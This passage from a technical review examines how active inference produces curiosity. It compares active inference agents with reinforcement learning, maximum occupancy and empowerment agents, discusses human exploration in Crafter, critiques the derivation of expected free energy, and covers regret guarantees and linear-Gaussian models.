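Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested their remaining distinction on FrozenLake, a standard task in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. They compared an active inference agent with two reinforcement learning agents. One used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and explored by occasionally acting at random. The other, a Bayesian agent, kept a belief about how the grid worked and acted on a model drawn at random from that belief.

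All three agents managed the task when the grid stayed the same. When the experimenters removed the reward, the active inference agent and the Bayesian reinforcement learning agent explored to improve their models, but the Q-learning agent did not. Exploration in this experiment thus depended more on whether an agent had beliefs about its world than on whether it used active inference. Neither reinforcement learning agent had an exploration bonus, because Sajid, Ball and colleagues argued that a bonus is justified only if it leads to more reward. The experiment therefore does not compare epistemic value with the bonuses that researchers developed for such cases.

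Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared active inference with an agent that has neither preferences nor any interest in information. It follows the maximum occupancy principle, which in their version means choosing actions so as to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ H(a|sₜ,bₜ)]

Here H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at time t, given its observable state s and its belief b. The agent tries to keep its behaviour as varied as possible for as long as possible. Since a dead agent has only one action available, the agent also tries to stay alive. Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that this amounts to a hidden preference for survival.

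The grid was five squares by five, with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, and a meal restored up to 15. The agents had to visit a source to find out whether it held food. The active inference agent was set to avoid running out of energy and had no preference among other states. When its choices were most consistent, it settled beside one source and survived for a long time. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made its choices more random, it wandered further but died sooner. At a setting where the two agents lived about equally long, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent did so 3.8 times.

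The agent that valued information explored less because it could gain more information by staying at one food source than by walking to the other. Each source had a 20 per cent chance of changing between full and empty at every step, so an agent that stayed at one gained about 0.5 nats of information per step about whether that source still held food. Walking to the other source took eight moves and yielded at most 0.69 nats on arrival. The food source works like the noisy screen modelled as a hidden state, except that it also feeds the agent. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more broadly where uncertainty is more spread out. Their comparison shows that varied behaviour does not require a term for information. It doesn't test which agent would learn more, because both already knew how the grid worked.

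They found that a third objective, empowerment, also kept an agent near one source. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it will observe later,

max I(A; O)

where I is the mutual information between actions A and later observations O, and the maximum is over ways of choosing actions. It is high where the agent has many options with distinct and predictable results. A random screen offers no empowerment, because nothing the agent does affects the image.

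### What drives people to explore

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) examined which of these objectives are associated with successful exploration in people. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over play Crafter, a simple game like Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a goal or a score. They counted how many of the game's achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, each player discovered.

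Adults who discovered more also visited a wider variety of states and scored higher on empowerment and information gain. Among the children, discoveries correlated with variety and empowerment, but not clearly with information gain. An earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), found no significant link with information gain for adults either. Both versions had the same numbers of players and the same formula for information gain, so the new result for adults may depend on details of the analysis.

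The study also measured information gain from counts of actions, not from changes in belief. A player who tried an action N times in a given state gained ln(1 + N) nats, so the first try added 0.69 nats and the hundredth added 0.01. The gain per try falls at about the same rate as novelty in active inference, but it does not depend on what the player already believed. Pressing a useless button for the first time counted as much as making a first tool. Lidayan, Du and colleagues suggest that this may explain the children's results, since the children tried many things that had no effect. The study therefore provides little evidence about epistemic value and none about salience. The correlations also do not show what motivated the players, because anyone who gets further in the game will see more states and have more options, whatever their reason for playing.

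The researchers also trained artificial agents on the game for a million steps each. Agents with a bonus inspired by information gain did about as well as the children on every measure except map coverage. They also did better on most measures than agents with a bonus for variety. The adults outperformed both after an average of about 2,700 actions, although they had a lifetime of experience to draw on.

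### Curious agents that choose their own preferences

Friston and his co-authors most want curiosity to help artificial agents learn from so few actions, which is the purpose of their term for curiosity about rules. They describe seeking out observations that reduce uncertainty as a hallmark of natural intelligence.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues also hope to avoid the need for a reward function, because designers find it hard to write one that captures what they want, and an agent may learn bad behaviour from a poorly specified one. They propose that an agent could instead explore out of curiosity, learn which outcomes it can bring about, and come to prefer those. In their simulations, such agents settled into stable behaviour. But the researchers acknowledge that an agent may come to prefer outcomes that a reward function would score as the worst.

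## Does expected free energy settle when to explore and when to exploit?

An agent must explore or it may miss better options, but it gains nothing from exploring unless it also uses what it learns. In 2015 Friston and his co-authors claimed that expected free energy resolves this dilemma between exploring and exploiting. On their account, an agent seeks information until there is none left to gain, then pursues the outcomes it prefers.

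The agent in the T-maze roughly explored first and then exploited, but the formula does not require this order. It adds epistemic and pragmatic value together, so an attractive enough outcome can make an agent exploit while it still has a lot to learn. A source of information that never runs out, such as a randomly flickering screen, can stop it from ever exploiting. The three-ball simulations of 2025 could not test whether exploration comes first, because the agent's preferences took effect only after it had found the rule.

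### Where the information term comes from

In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, Parr and Friston (2019) summarise Friston's original argument for the formula, which is by contradiction. A creature that minimises free energy acts on its beliefs about what it will do. If it did not believe it would choose policies that minimise free energy, it would choose other policies, and so would not minimise free energy. It must therefore expect to choose the policies with the lowest expected free energy.

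Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, objected that this argument leaves open which quantity counts as the free energy of a future that the agent has not yet observed. They proposed a "free energy of the future", which keeps the ordinary formula and averages it over the observations the agent predicts. It looks very similar to expected free energy:

F_future(π) = E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln P(o,s)]

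G(π) = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P(o,s)]

P(o,s) is the joint probability of an observation and a hidden state under a model that includes the agent's preferences. The only difference is that F_future contains the agent's belief after the observation and G its belief before it. Subtracting one line from the other gives

G(π) = F_future(π) − E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π)]

where the last average is the expected information gain. Ordinary free energy includes a cost for moving a belief away from the prior. The free energy of the future carries this cost forward, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent minimising it would explore as little as possible.

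That conclusion depends on how preferences enter the model. If they apply only to observations, as in the 2015 formula, and the agent infers hidden states exactly, F_future reduces to minus the extrinsic value, so the agent is indifferent to information. In the original two-arm example, F_future would be the same for the cue and for an untried arm. Either way, curiosity appears only when someone subtracts the information gain, and Millidge and colleagues describe curiosity as present "by construction".

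The subtraction also weakens the connection with surprise. The free energy of the future cannot fall below the agent's expected surprise, so lowering it limits that surprise. Expected free energy is normally below expected surprise, and an agent can lower it by gaining information while expected surprise stays the same.

Millidge and colleagues suggested starting instead from the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants. This divergence contains the same information gain, but it also favours unpredictable observations. If the agent has preferences only over observations, the two effects combine to leave the risk term of expected free energy without the ambiguity term. In the original example, the cue and an untried arm carry equal risk, so this agent would have no reason to look at the cue either.

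Parr and Friston had already noticed part of the problem. They found that the free energy of a future without observations reduced to a complexity cost, which they called unsatisfying because the agent knows that observations will arrive. They proposed a generalised free energy, which treats future observations as hidden states that the agent has beliefs about. This gives beliefs about policies the same form without assuming that the agent expects to minimise G. But their formula counts uncertainty about future observations and uncertainty about future states separately, as if the two were unrelated. This changes the result by exactly the expected information gain, so curiosity still depends on the choice of formula.

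A later justification starts from physics. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston argues that systems that persist by returning to a characteristic set of states will appear to minimise expected free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) develops a version that assigns probabilities to whole paths through time, where expected free energy determines which path the system is most likely to take. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) rearranges the resulting quantity into expected value plus expected information gain.

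This avoids the objection by no longer deriving expected free energy from ordinary free energy. It also changes the formula's purpose, which is now to describe how a system that already persists will typically behave. Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which describes a ball's motion but is not a method for throwing one. Similarly, the derivation does not show that an agent designed to minimise expected free energy will learn enough before it starts to exploit.

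### The scale of preferences and the length of the plan

Suppose the agent with two arms and a cue now has log preferences of +4 for a reward, −2 for no reward and 0 for seeing the cue. An untried arm then has an extrinsic value of 1. Suppose also that the agent cannot leave an arm once it has chosen it. Its scores (−G) depend on how far ahead it looks:

| First move | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
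|---|---|---|
| Look at the cue | 0.69 | 4.09 |
| Try an arm | 1.37 | 2.51 |

The agent gambles on an arm if it plans one step ahead, but reads the cue if it plans two, because it can then go to the good arm, which is worth 3.4. If it gambles first, it has to stay in that arm, which adds another 1 in extrinsic value and a little more information. If it could switch arms after a disappointing result, gambling first would score 4.43 and would again be the better choice.

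The scale of the preferences also matters. If the agent divides them all by four, an untried arm scores only 0.62, and even an agent that looks one step ahead will read the cue. In ordinary decision theory, multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change any choice. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues point out in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) that preferences in active inference, unlike utilities, have meaningful units, but the designer still has to choose the numbers.

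The usual formula scores fixed sequences of actions. As *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains, it therefore does not represent how later actions would depend on what the agent observes. Sophisticated inference removes this limitation. The agent imagines each possible outcome of an action, works out what it would then believe, and scores the actions it might take next:

G(a) = risk(a) + ambiguity(a) + E[G(a′)]

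Here a′ is the next action, and the average is over the outcomes of a and the actions the agent would be likely to take after each. The same calculation gives G(a′), and so on for as many steps as the agent plans ahead. In the simulations, the agent ignored any branch with a probability below 1 in 16, to keep the number of branches manageable.

Friston and colleagues tested this in the T-maze, with a cue that was right 95 per cent of the time and a reward that soon settled on one side. An agent that planned two moves ahead stopped visiting the cue at trial 16, and one that planned a single move ahead stopped at trial 10. When the researchers made the cue slightly unpleasant, the two-move agent still used it, stopping at trial 12, but the one-move agent stayed in the centre throughout and learned nothing. When an agent switches to exploiting, and whether it explores at all, therefore depends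 on how far ahead it plans.

Planning further ahead also reduces the need for the epistemic term, as with the utility maximiser in the T-maze. In the altered two-arm example, the cue would then score higher on reward alone, by 3.4 to 2. Friston and colleagues accept that if the agent always takes its best-scoring action, sophisticated inference becomes Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, except that the agent also values information the task does not require.

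### Losing the best action for good

A good exploration method should let an agent find the best action and then stick to it. Researchers measure this by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that acted optimally from the start. If regret grows in proportion to time, the agent keeps losing reward at the same average rate. If it grows with the square root of time, an agent that runs 100 times as long loses only 10 times as much reward, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

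*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method with strong guarantees on regret. Both agents learn the probabilities of moving between states by counting. Bayes-UCBVI adds an exploration bonus large enough to cover how much it might be underestimating an action. This possible error shrinks as 1/√n after n visits, whereas novelty shrinks as 1/n. Between 10 and 1,000 visits, the error falls about 10-fold and novelty about 100-fold.

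Suppose an action succeeds 52 per cent of the time, a success is worth 1, and a reliable alternative is always worth 0.5. After 100 attempts, an unlucky agent might have had only 45 successes, so it values the action at 0.45. The novelty of another attempt is about 0.005 nats. If a nat counts as much as one unit of reward, the total is 0.455, and the agent turns to the alternative. Choosing the alternative gives it no information about the first action, so it never corrects its mistake.

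Kandemir and Çelikok proved that this can happen in a problem with four states and two actions. If an agent always takes the action with the highest score and gives novelty a fixed weight, there is at least a 1 in 24 chance that it will choose the best action only a limited number of times, however long it continues. Its expected regret therefore grows linearly, and a larger fixed weight only postpones the problem.

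Friston's agents often choose partly at random, which prevents them from abandoning an action completely. But at a fixed precision, they also never stop choosing worse actions, so their regret still grows linearly. The proof does not cover agents that adjust their precision as they learn. Salience can also lead an agent to keep choosing an inferior action because its results are less predictable, even when the agent already knows all the probabilities and rewards.

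Kandemir and Çelikok repair the formula by taking the square root of novelty. If two beliefs differ by D nats, the average values they predict can differ by at most R√(D/2), where R is the range of possible values. In the example, D is 0.005 and R is 1, which gives 0.05, exactly the amount by which the unlucky agent's estimate falls short of the alternative. The main part of their bonus is

b = 2R√(ℓ × novelty)

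where R is now the range of values the agent expects from the next step onwards, and ℓ is a factor that allows for bad luck and grows only slowly. This changes the exchange rate between nats and reward as the agent learns, which no fixed scale of preferences can do.

With the new bonus, regret grows roughly with the square root of time. For a fixed reward, however, the guarantee is weaker than that of Bayes-UCBVI. Bayes-UCBVI only has to allow for errors that affect the value of its current goal, and gathering other information distracts from that goal.

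When goals change in response to what the agent has observed, the repaired agent has the advantage instead. Bayes-UCBVI can then fail badly, because a new goal may depend on the very probabilities it has misjudged. Novelty does not depend on the goal, so the repaired agent allows for errors under every goal at once. This could help agents that set their own goals from experience, like those Sajid and colleagues proposed. Some older reinforcement learning methods share this advantage with active inference, because they also allow for errors in all the probabilities together.

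### Guarantees for a curious enough agent

A more favourable result came out in February. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, proved that an agent can both learn the truth and keep its regret under control if it is curious enough. Their agent chooses the action x that maximises

β × I(x) − E[h(o)]

where I(x) is the expected information gain, β is the weight on curiosity and h(o) is the agent's estimate of how far an outcome falls short of the best one. The curiosity is sufficient if, for at least one action, the weighted information is worth at least as much as the expected shortfall:

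β ≥ min E[h(o)] / I(x)

The minimum is over the available actions. The two papers do not contradict each other, because Li and colleagues allow the weight to change. As the agent learns, I(x) shrinks, so the required weight can rise unless the expected shortfall shrinks as quickly. Kandemir and Çelikok calculate that, in their setting, for regret to grow no faster than the square root of the number of attempts, the weight on novelty would have to grow at least that fast.

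Li and colleagues also make assumptions that rule out much of the difficulty. Their result on learning requires that, for the actions the agent takes, its wrong hypotheses predict a larger shortfall on average than the true hypothesis does. An agent that has settled on a reliable alternative does not meet this condition if all its hypotheses make the same predictions about that alternative. The result then puts no limit on how long learning will take.

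Li and colleagues' result on regret concerns the search for the best point of a smooth unknown function, where one choice does not affect which choices are available later. In Kandemir and Çelikok's problems, actions change the agent's situation. Li and colleagues also assume that the estimate h is close to the true shortfall. Their bound adds the remaining error at every step, so a constant error allows regret to grow linearly. They observed roughly linear growth in a simulated power grid with 40 settings to adjust.

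Too much curiosity can also make an agent perform worse. In a test on a function of one variable, the smallest curiosity weight that still counted as sufficient gave the lowest regret, while with larger weights the agent wasted attempts on gathering information. Li and colleagues advise reducing the weight over time when searching for the best option, but elsewhere suggest raising it when little information is available. An agent near the end of its search may be in both situations, and the theory does not yet provide a schedule that reconciles the two recommendations.

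### When no action is more informative than another

In some models, expected free energy does not produce curiosity at all. Engineers often describe a moving object with a linear-Gaussian model, in which the state changes linearly, observations are linear in the state, and all the noise follows a normal distribution of fixed size. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, builds on a proof by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries that active inference agents in such models have no epistemic drive. For a single variable that the agent observes directly, the expected information gain is

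½ ln((V + R) / R)

where V is the variance of the agent's prediction and R is the variance of the observation noise. An action that pushes the object to one side changes its predicted position but neither variance. Every such action therefore has the same epistemic value, and only the preferences affect the choice.

This is reasonable behaviour, because exploring would not help. Control theorists showed decades ago that, in linear systems with quadratic costs, a controller can act as if its best estimate were true if its actions cannot affect the estimate's accuracy.

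Corva shows that curiosity returns if the noise depends on the object's position, as when a sensor becomes less accurate with distance. In a worked example, V is 2 and the noise variance at position x is 1 + x². Staying at 0 gives an expected information gain of 0.55 nats, while moving to 2 gives 0.17. With constant noise, the two gains would be equal. The calculation uses a common approximation that evaluates the noise only at the predicted position, and it assumes that the agent already knows where its sensor works best.
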